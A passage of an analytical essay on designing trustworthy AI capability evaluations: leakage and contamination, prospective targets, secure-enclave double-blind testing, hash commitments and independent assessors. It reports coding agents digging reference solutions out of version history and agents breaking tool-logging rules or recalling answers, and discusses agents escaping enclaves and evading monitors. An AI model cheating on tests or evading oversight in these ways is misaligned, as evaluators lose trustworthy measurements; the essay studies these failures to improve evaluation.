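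The winner solved 7.5% of the problems, according to dig.watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in about the same period was 74.9%. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but the entrants were also much weaker because they had to run offline with limited computing power, which favoured small models. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* quotes Konwinski's view that large developers would have scored differently with their biggest models. The new problems may also have been harder. Running the same entries on both sets of problems would have removed the difference between entrants, leaving contamination and difficulty as the main explanations.

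The first round established that organisers can close entries and find the targets afterwards. A model frozen before anyone reported a fault cannot have been trained on that fault, even if a programmer has fixed it by the time the model runs.

CAFA 5, a contest in predicting what proteins do, was more strictly prospective because the organisers chose proteins whose sequences were public but whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. Sculley and colleagues report that 1,625 teams entered through Kaggle in 2023. Months after entries closed, the organisers scored the predictions against newly published discoveries. Unlike CASP, CAFA had no laboratory committed to supplying each answer. A protein that nobody studied in those months could not count towards the score, so the results depended partly on which proteins biologists chose to study. Still, CAFA showed that a strictly prospective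 test could handle more than a thousand teams at once.

In ForecastBench, models and people estimate the probability of world events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score the estimates when the outcomes are known. They can settle some questions within days, whereas CAFA's organisers had to wait for laboratory work. Older tests that used past events could not separate good judgement from memory. In the first ForecastBench comparison, in 2024, expert forecasters beat the best model, but that result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

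### When the model can search for the answer

Agents, meaning models that use software tools and work for long periods without help, can also look for the answer while the test is running. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that coding agents found the reference solutions to a company's own programming test in the project's version history and in earlier proposed changes.

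*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents predict the results of laboratory experiments. An agent receives a description of an experiment and has up to eight hours to rank the candidates by predicted result. One task lists 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in a single additive, and the agent must order them by yield. The benchmark has 100 public tasks from 85 recent papers and 16 private ones from unpublished experiments. Laboratories had already measured the private results, so those tasks are sealed but not prospective.

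The score is a rank correlation. For *n* candidates, if *d* is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured rank, then, without ties,

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. An agent that ranks four candidates correctly except for swapping the top two scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, but a random ranking of four would score at least 0.8 one time in six. The researchers therefore also calculated, for each task, the score that only 5% of random rankings exceed.

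The evaluation covered 13 agent configurations, each a model with particular settings and software. On the public tasks, the adjusted averages ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. The agents' predictions agreed more closely with one another (0.52) than with the experimental results (0.33), partly because the agents tended to predict that results would rise or fall steadily with conditions such as temperature. Without the measurements, an observer might have mistaken this agreement for accuracy.

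The answers to the public tasks are in published papers, and the agents had web access. The rules barred agents from using the source study and required them to search only through tools that logged their requests, and to stop if they came across a result. The tools did not block requests. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a tool returned something that identified the source study. In 42% of their reports, agents disclosed that they remembered some results. In almost a quarter of runs, agents sent at least one request outside the logged tools, most often to download software.

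These exposures seem to have made little difference. Runs in which a tool had returned an identifier scored 0.053 higher on average than comparable runs, a gap that chance could explain. But the detector looked only for identifiers, so it could have missed cases where an agent found the same result on another web page.

The private tasks are a better check because no search could find their answers. Twelve of the 13 configurations still beat random ranking. Of the 11 that completed enough private tasks to compare, about half did better than on the public tasks and half did worse. If the configurations had relied heavily on retrieved or remembered answers, their scores should have dropped across the group. The evidence is limited, though, because the private tasks came from only four series of experiments and the researchers had selected the public ones partly by difficulty.

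Unpublished results can also be easy to predict. All 13 configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 at ranking a set of battery liquids by conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 at ranking liquids from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand. General chemical knowledge was enough to predict conductivity but nearly useless for predicting voltage range, even though neither set of results had been published.

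Organisers could stop models from looking up answers by cutting off web access, as the K Prize did. But real attackers can use the web, so a model tested for dangerous capabilities without it may look safer than it is. A prospective test lets the model search freely, since there is no answer to find. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for prospective targets now that agents do so much of their work online.

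### Clues in the data

Keeping an answer secret is of little use if entrants can infer it from the way the question was prepared. Sculley and colleagues describe several cases from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In one, entrants had to find artificial signals hidden in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the original times on them, so entrants could group the files by label by sorting them by time. A subtler fault was that the program that created the artificial signals stored numbers at lower precision than the recordings did, which slightly changed the averages and revealed which files contained a signal.

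In one contest, on predicting how long AI programs take to run, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same random sequence, and teams noticed that the order of one group helped them with the other. In another, on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the hidden test data.

A prospective test would have prevented some of these mistakes, because organisers cannot sort files by an answer they do not have or publish a graph of data that nobody has collected. Other clues to the answer would remain. Sculley and colleagues mention medical contests in which the scanner model was related to how common a disease was. A hospital that sends its sickest patients to one machine creates that pattern even before anyone has diagnosed them.

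Tests of dangerous capabilities are most likely to contain clues that give away the answer when testers build the targets themselves. If testers plant a flaw in a program, the altered section may differ in style or date from the rest, and a model could find the flaw from that difference without being able to find a natural one.

### Whether anyone can repeat the test

Sculley and colleagues conclude from these cases that evaluators should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, no fixed, published test can be both reproducible by others and robust against leakage, and they would give up reproducibility. They recommend repeating the procedure with fresh questions each time and testing many models at once, so that the questions are new to all of them.

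The paper by Sculley and colleagues includes some evidence against the need for targets whose answers are not yet known. Earlier researchers collected new pictures for a famous image recognition test and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed, even though the original test had been reused for years. Sculley and colleagues say this surprised them, but reply that those models learned from a known set of pictures, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test itself. A stable ranking would not be enough for safety decisions, because a capability threshold concerns how much a model can do, and contamination could raise every model's score without changing their order.

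They also consider the objection that a deadline shuts out good late entries. They answer that combining the best Kaggle entries rarely improves much on the winner, so the contests already get nearly all they can from the data. That may be true of Kaggle, but a developer that finishes a model the week after a contest still needs either new targets, which may be harder or easier, or the old ones, whose answers may have leaked.

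Outsiders can also find mistakes in fixed public tests, an advantage the paper underrates. Anyone could read the SWE-bench problems and notice that a test required a function name the problem never mentioned. If organisers keep their questions secret and use them once, a faulty reference answer may decide a result before anybody outside has seen it. The paper also comes from an interested party, Kaggle, which belongs to Google and runs the kind of contest the paper recommends. The paper does admit that every contest has more ways to go wrong than to go right.

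First Proof avoids much of this conflict by keeping its questions secret only until the test. It then publishes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the logs, so outsiders can check the grading and look for errors. But they cannot repeat the test on a new model with the same confidence, so each round needs ten new questions. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician comes across and solves only a few suitable ones a year.

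## Keeping targets secret from the company that runs the model

CASP sends its targets to entrants, who run their programs on their own computers. Sharing the targets does little harm, because the protein sequence does not contain the answer, CASP uses each target only once, and expert groups may add their own judgement. Tests of AI models are more easily spoiled. To test a closed model, one that the public cannot download, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer. The developer could then train its next model on them, have its staff work out the answers, or recognise the test and treat it differently from ordinary use. Good questions are also expensive to write, so evaluators want to reuse them.

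### What each side has to protect

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let *P*ᴅ be the information a developer wants to keep private and *R*ᴅ the information it needs from the evaluator, and let *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴇ be the same for the evaluator. The problem arises when the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, and the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide:

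*P*ᴅ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴅ ≠ ∅.

The developer's main secret is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Developers also guard their training methods and the versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests. Evaluators particularly want those versions when they test for dangerous capabilities.

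Evaluators mainly need to keep the questions secret, both to avoid contamination and because questions about cyber attacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. They may also want to hide how they score the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of a developer gaming the test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other clues to detect an official test, and changed how their emission controls worked. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

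The developer needs assurance that evaluators are keeping to the agreed tasks and storing sensitive material safely. The easiest way to get it is to watch them work, but this exposes the questions, which the developer does not strictly need to see.

Hiding a test from the developer may also weaken elicitation, because a developer usually knows best how to get strong performance from its own model. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information and deeper access, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort.

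### Four ways to divide the trust

| Remedy | What it protects | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and no-logging promise | The model, which stays with the developer | The developer keeps no copy of the questions |
| Copy of the weights for the evaluator | The questions, which stay with the evaluator | The evaluator does not leak the model or let anyone steal it |
| Neutral intermediary | Each side's secrets from the other | The intermediary is competent, secure and unbiased |
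| Secure hardware | Each side's secrets from the other | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software on the machine |

Evaluators usually rely on contracts and no-logging promises to keep targets secret from the developer. They normally reach a closed model through the developer's interface, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify a promise to keep no data. Evaluators also have little power to demand stronger protections, since most outside testing is voluntary and a developer can withdraw. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, dealt with the risk by keeping a separate "semi-private" set of questions for models behind commercial interfaces. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that set and withheld their fully private questions.

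An evaluator with a copy of the weights could run the whole test on its own computers. This is easy with open-weight models, but developers are reluctant to hand over closed ones. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. An intermediary with access to both the model and the questions could run the test with existing technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the test.

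### Why promises may not settle doubt

In September 2026, researchers in two fields said that an AI company had announced results close to unpublished work they had already entered into that company's products. Neither case involved a test, but both depended on whether outsiders could check what a company had done with confidential text.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on whether the equations can "blow up", meaning produce infinite speeds. In August they proved blowup for the related Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth force. Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When he asked OpenAI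 about this, the company told him its model did not look up user data but gave him no answer about training. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, almost nobody else was using this approach, and Buckmaster called for an independent investigation. He also said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was accusing nobody.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and that its agents finished the proof four days later. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that its own Euler result differed because it used no outside force. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped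 to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement the company made the next day that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

There is an innocent explanation for the similarity. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. OpenAI's stronger denial also covers August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough, though not necessarily the whole project. But OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "impossible" in about a day, and outsiders could not check either statement. Live Science was unsure whether Buckmaster's account came under OpenAI's business or consumer terms, which could determine whether the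 company was allowed to train on the drafts.

The second dispute was over Anthropic's announcement that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific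 discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Both companies may be telling the truth. Two groups that search similar data, or start from the same published ideas, can reach the same result independently. But an evaluator who sends secret questions to a developer is in much the same position as these researchers. If a later model does surprisingly well, the evaluator will have only the developer's word that the questions played no part.

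### The DeepMind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test designed to need less trust. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as the first evaluation of its kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. There were four partners:

- the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body
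- AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI
- MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks
- OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the test

The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory. Someone who owns the machine, or even takes out the memory, should see only scrambled data. The chip also produces a fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Users can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to, a check called attestation. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

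1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. In return, that party can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code need to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and questions to develop against.
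5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The test cannot start until both sides approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

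AVERI went first, using prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyber attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff evaluate them. The Singapore institute then ran a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

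The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about the safety of Gemini. The report also doesn't say what the test cost. It puts the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia. The bottleneck was human work on legal agreements and code review. Still, the pilot was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used the same software but had no secrets to protect, because it ran an old public model, GPT-2, on five rows of public biology questions.

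### What the evidence proves, and who still has to be trusted

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip has loaded software with a particular fingerprint. If both sides can inspect that software and build it themselves, they can work out what it will do with their data. A dishonest cloud company would then need the chip maker's help to read the questions. Trask and colleagues argue that evaluators can be confident the questions will stay secret if such collusion is unlikely.

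In the pilot, however, the cloud company was Google, the same company the evaluators were trying to hide the questions from. Google also signed and verified the attestation reports. Part of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering, so some of it was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version that ran, because the build uses private signing keys. Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as timing or power use, which the building's owner is well placed to measure.

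The pilot therefore protects better against accidents than against a determined developer. Accidents still matter. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested. In an ordinary test, questions left in a forgotten log file could end up in the next training run, whereas in the pilot somebody at Google would probably have had to subvert the system on purpose. A neutral cloud company and an independent verifier would make that even harder.

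In the pilot, "double-blind" meant that neither side could see the other's secrets. This is narrower than its meaning in medicine, where it usually means that neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the treatment. AVERI's staff still knew whose model they were grading. The prompts were a held-out set with better protection than usual, so the test was not prospective.

### Sealing the targets with a hash

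Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the organisers changed a question or an answer after seeing the results. A hash commitment solves this problem with little effort. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.

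Suppose the answer to a multiple-choice question is option 2. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the character "2" into a 64-character string beginning d4735e3a, and "1" into one beginning 6b86b273. The organisers publish the first string before the test and reveal the answer afterwards. Anyone can then run "2" through the function and see that the result matches the published string. The strings would differ if the organisers had switched to option 1.

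In this simple form the commitment would reveal the answer, because an entrant could hash every option and see which one matched. The organisers should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and publish that number with the answer. One hash can cover a set of targets, with their reference answers and scoring rules.

The method proves only that the file existed when the organisers published the string and has not changed since. The answers could still be wrong, and the organisers could have shown them to someone else. Organisers could also publish strings for several versions and later reveal whichever suits them, so the rules should allow only one commitment for each test.

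Publishing a hash would have settled little in the September disputes. The Copenhagen team could have used a hash of its draft to prove that it already had the finding when it published the hash, but not to show whether the draft had influenced Claude. In an AI test, a hash lets outsiders check that the organisers did not alter the targets, while an enclave makes it harder for the developer to read them.

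### Long tests with tools and networks

The pilot gave prompts to a small model running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much larger. In these tests, an agent may work for hours, write and run its own programs, and attack a simulated company network.

Model size is probably the easier obstacle. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many chips with encrypted connections between them, and name this as their next goal. Harnesses that call several companies' models, such as ProofCouncil, would be awkward because each company would have to put its model's weights into the enclave.

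Giving the agent tools is harder, because the enclave protects the questions by letting almost nothing out. Organisers could put the simulated network inside the enclave for the agent to attack. But if the agent could also search the live web, a query naming a program and its version number, for example, would reveal to the search company which software the test involved. In a test of a Google model, that company might well be Google. Organisers could instead load a saved copy of part of the web into the enclave, but the agent would then have less information than a real attacker.

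Code review is also harder. In the pilot, both sides could approve the code before the test began, but an agent writes new code as it goes. The enclave would have to confine that code even if the agent tried to break out. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help, because an agent that altered its own weights or surroundings would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. But the chip they describe fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so the system would have to keep checking during the test to catch later changes.

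Someone also has to monitor a capable agent while it carries out attacks, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but a sealed enclave would shut out the developer's monitors by design. The evaluator could monitor the agent instead, but would need the skill and authority to stop the test, and would probably be slower than the developer to notice that a broken tool was limiting the model's performance.

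Enclaves therefore look most useful for fixed sets of questions and for self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program without web access. For longer tests, organisers may do better to let the developer see each target and use it only once. Prospective targets would suit this approach best, although the developer's staff could still help the model find an answer.

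## Independent assessors in place of self-reporting

Encryption can stop a developer from reading the targets, but someone still has to mark the answers and interpret the results. Premise 2 of the proposal holds that outside assessors remove the bias of self-reporting. Some of the clearest evidence of such a bias comes from biology, where researchers have compared scientists' reports on their own methods with what others later found.

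### How much authors overrate their own methods

In 2011 Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky surveyed papers that introduced new computational methods in biology, and asked how often the authors had found their own method best. They called the problem of researchers judging their own methods the "self-assessment trap". Most methods tested on more than two measures of performance did not come first on all of them, so an author who reported only one or two could easily make a method look like a clear winner. Stolovitzky had some interest in the conclusion because he had founded DREAM, a series of blind contests. Authors could also have found their own methods best because new methods ought to be better than old ones.

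Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to separate progress from bias by checking inventors' comparisons against neutral ones. They studied programs that clean up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. Whenever a program's inventors had compared it with an older one, the researchers looked for later papers in which people with no stake in either program had made the same comparison. The inventors ranked the newer program higher in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). The neutral researchers ranked it higher in only 49.5 of 77 (64.3%), counting a tie as half.

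The newer programs were better on average, since two equally good programs would each win half the time. But anyone who read only the inventors' papers would have expected the newer programs to win almost always. The survey was small, it did not account for how large the differences were, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral.

None of this requires dishonesty. Buchka and colleagues point out that researchers who get a bad result from their own method will look for a bug, but may accept a bad result from a competitor's method. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same habit could work in the opposite direction. A developer that hopes for a low score may examine a surprisingly high score carefully but accept a surprisingly low one, even if a broken tool caused it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in AI companies, and it cannot be estimated from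 the biology figures because the inventors there all wanted to score well.

### Four parts of independence

"Independent" can describe very different arrangements, so it helps to separate four powers that a developer may keep or give up.

1. **Choosing the targets.** Whoever chooses can avoid the subjects in which a model is most dangerous, or pick problems that are far too hard.
2. **Running the test.** The person at the controls decides how much work goes into elicitation and how many attempts the model gets, and can quietly repeat a run.
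3. **Judging the entries.** Judges mark the answers and interpret the marks, for example by deciding whether a score of 40% means that a model could help a novice.
4. **Publishing the results.** A developer that controls publication can delay a bad result, soften it or leave it out.

Two announcements about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, show what happens when a developer gives up only one of these powers. On 19 July OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former Olympiad medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked its proofs.

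The difference mattered because both models had scored exactly the minimum for gold. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's graders did not have the official marking guidelines, and that losing one point would have lowered the result from gold to silver. Official marking removed that doubt about Google DeepMind's result and meant that no company with an interest in the outcome had picked the judges.

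Both companies still ran their own models. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could confirm that a proof was correct but could not check how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped. The public had to rely on the companies' own accounts of those points.

| Arrangement | Chooses the targets | Runs the test | Judges | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
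| A developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| OpenAI at the Olympiad | Olympiad | OpenAI | Former medallists picked by OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind at the Olympiad | Olympiad | Google DeepMind | Olympiad coordinators | Google DeepMind |
| CASP | Organisers, from laboratories' offers | Entrants | Assessors who do not compete in that part | Organisers and assessors |
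| First Proof, second and third batches | Mathematicians | Organisers | Expert referees | Organisers |

OpenAI also published its proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again. Publication can make up for a weak choice of judge if outsiders know how to check the work. But a developer can't safely publish a model's complete instructions for making a pathogen, so few people will be able to repeat the judging. Independent judging therefore matters more in such a test than it did at the Olympiad.

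### What developers disclose about their own tests

When developers judge their own models, outsiders have to rely on model reports. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what those reports should contain, starting with question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Their checklist has 28 items, though some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. It covers, for example, how many questions the test had, who marked the answers, which safeguards were active, how well human experts did, and what result would have shown that the model lacked the capability.

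The question about safeguards matters because if a developer tests only the version of a model that refuses dangerous requests, a low score may reflect the refusals. Anyone who later bypasses them will have a more capable model than the reported score indicated. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

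When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have an outsider's assurance that the withheld details exist and support the conclusion, although they still cannot check the reasoning themselves.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some of the required information about at least one test, and for eight of those 16, at least one gave all of it. No single test met nearly as many criteria.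 The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough for one test, because the experts took a harder version. Omitting the expert scores matters because a score below expert level is a natural reason to conclude that a model is not yet dangerous, and Gemini did not clearly score below the experts on any test.

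Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary, which would reveal little of the test.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None fully described how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, and none stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The second gap is perhaps more serious, because without such a statement a developer can find a reason to discount almost any score after seeing it.

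These findings have limits. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the review is a baseline for judging later reports. All three reviewers had helped write the standard, though they reduced the scope for personal judgement by having two people assess most tests separately, and they gave the companies a chance to object. More fundamentally, STREAM measures how well developers describe their tests, not how useful the tests are.

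### Outside testing today

Government institutes and non-profits already test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its evaluation team in November 2023 and tests models before and after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, argued that outsiders have no conflict of interest, even in choosing which risks to examine. State bodies can also draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. In cyber security, AISI now tests models on its own simulated company networks and publishes the results.

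At the time, AISI thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify that a model was safe. It described three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier led to testing at the next. Light, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Standard tests added manual work and took one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, which could include studies with human volunteers, took several weeks.

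Developers do not always allow that long. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Under AISI's earlier timetable, that was enough time to run the light tests but not to finish checking and reporting them.

Outside testing can also serve different purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum's guide to third-party assessments distinguishes three. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning. In robustness testing, they apply their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A model report could describe all three as outside testing, but helping a developer build a test is not an independent assessment. Confirmation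 is also limited, because a reviewer who works within the developer's approach may miss a danger that the approach leaves out.

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for how much outsiders get to see. They define three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black box: evaluators send questions and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
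| AL2 | Grey box: evaluators also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White box: evaluators see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their reading of the code, and they expect the standards to change.

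Evaluators may also get different amounts of time with a model before release: none, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for that particular model and fix those that don't work. A team that had to report in four days could make little use of extensive access to the model's internals.

### Whether outsiders know the model well enough

The worry about weak elicitation with secret targets applies to outside testing in general, since a developer's staff usually know their own model best. The Frontier Model Forum makes a mild version of this objection, saying that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them.

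The objection is strongest when evaluators have little access. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can use only the public version of a model may trigger its safeguards and mistake a refusal for inability. Limits on the number of questions can also leave them with too few results to draw a firm conclusion. If evaluators can read the model's written reasoning, they can more easily tell whether it failed or declined to try. Developers therefore cause some of the outsiders' ignorance by restricting access, and could reduce it by granting more.

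Giving evaluators more access also creates risks. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest one could misuse a version of the model that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and interfaces that allow deeper tests without handing over the weights. Company staff would still have to set these up, often just before a release.

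A second reply is that knowledge of the test can matter as much as knowledge of the model. OpenAI tested o3 on practical virology questions written by SecureBio, a non-profit, using a format in which the model picks a single correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, perhaps because this easier version had reached its ceiling. SecureBio recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct option. According to Reed and colleagues, when SecureBio later ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The outside assessors had therefore detected an improvement that the developer's own test missed. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after OpenAI's report.

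CASP avoids most of the problem by letting entrants run their own methods. An AI test could do the same, with the developer's staff operating the model in front of observers. But this would give control of the test back to the developer, which, unlike a CASP entrant, may prefer a low score.

As a compromise, the developer and the independent assessors could both run the model on comparable targets, and the higher score would count. The result would then benefit from the developer's knowledge without being lowered by a half-hearted effort on its part. Testing twice would cost more, and it would still miss any ability that neither team managed to draw out.

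### Dependence on the companies being tested

The main objection to premise 2 is that formally independent assessors can still depend on a developer for money, access or cooperation. CASP itself ran into this problem. Its US National Institutes of Health grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for 2023 and a project period ending on 31 May 2025. Science and STAT reported on the funding crisis that followed. In July 2025 Google DeepMind, a past winner, rescued the contest with a one-off gift.

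The donor has another link to the contest. CASP lists John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the work on AlphaFold2, among the seven members of its scientific advisory board for 2026. Assessing is a separate role, and the assessors CASP names for that round work at universities and public research institutes.

The gift probably did little harm. CASP publishes its data, so a rival could recalculate a suspicious ranking. The contest also prefers targets in 2026 that AlphaFold3 fails to predict well, which a donor that wanted to look good would be unlikely to request. But a contest that survives on a single donation has no assured funding for its next round, so its organisers may be tempted to favour a likely donor.

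The same arrangement would be more worrying in a test of dangerous capabilities, where an adverse finding could delay a product. An organiser that relied on one developer for its budget would have a reason to avoid or soften such findings. Public money, or a fund that several developers must pay into, would reduce this dependence. Public money is not entirely secure either, as CASP's organisers discovered, so the organiser would need funding guaranteed for several rounds in advance.

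Evaluators depend on developers for money, and they also need developers' employees to explain what they are looking at. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

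The Associated Press gave both accounts a week later, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The company did not say what information was involved.

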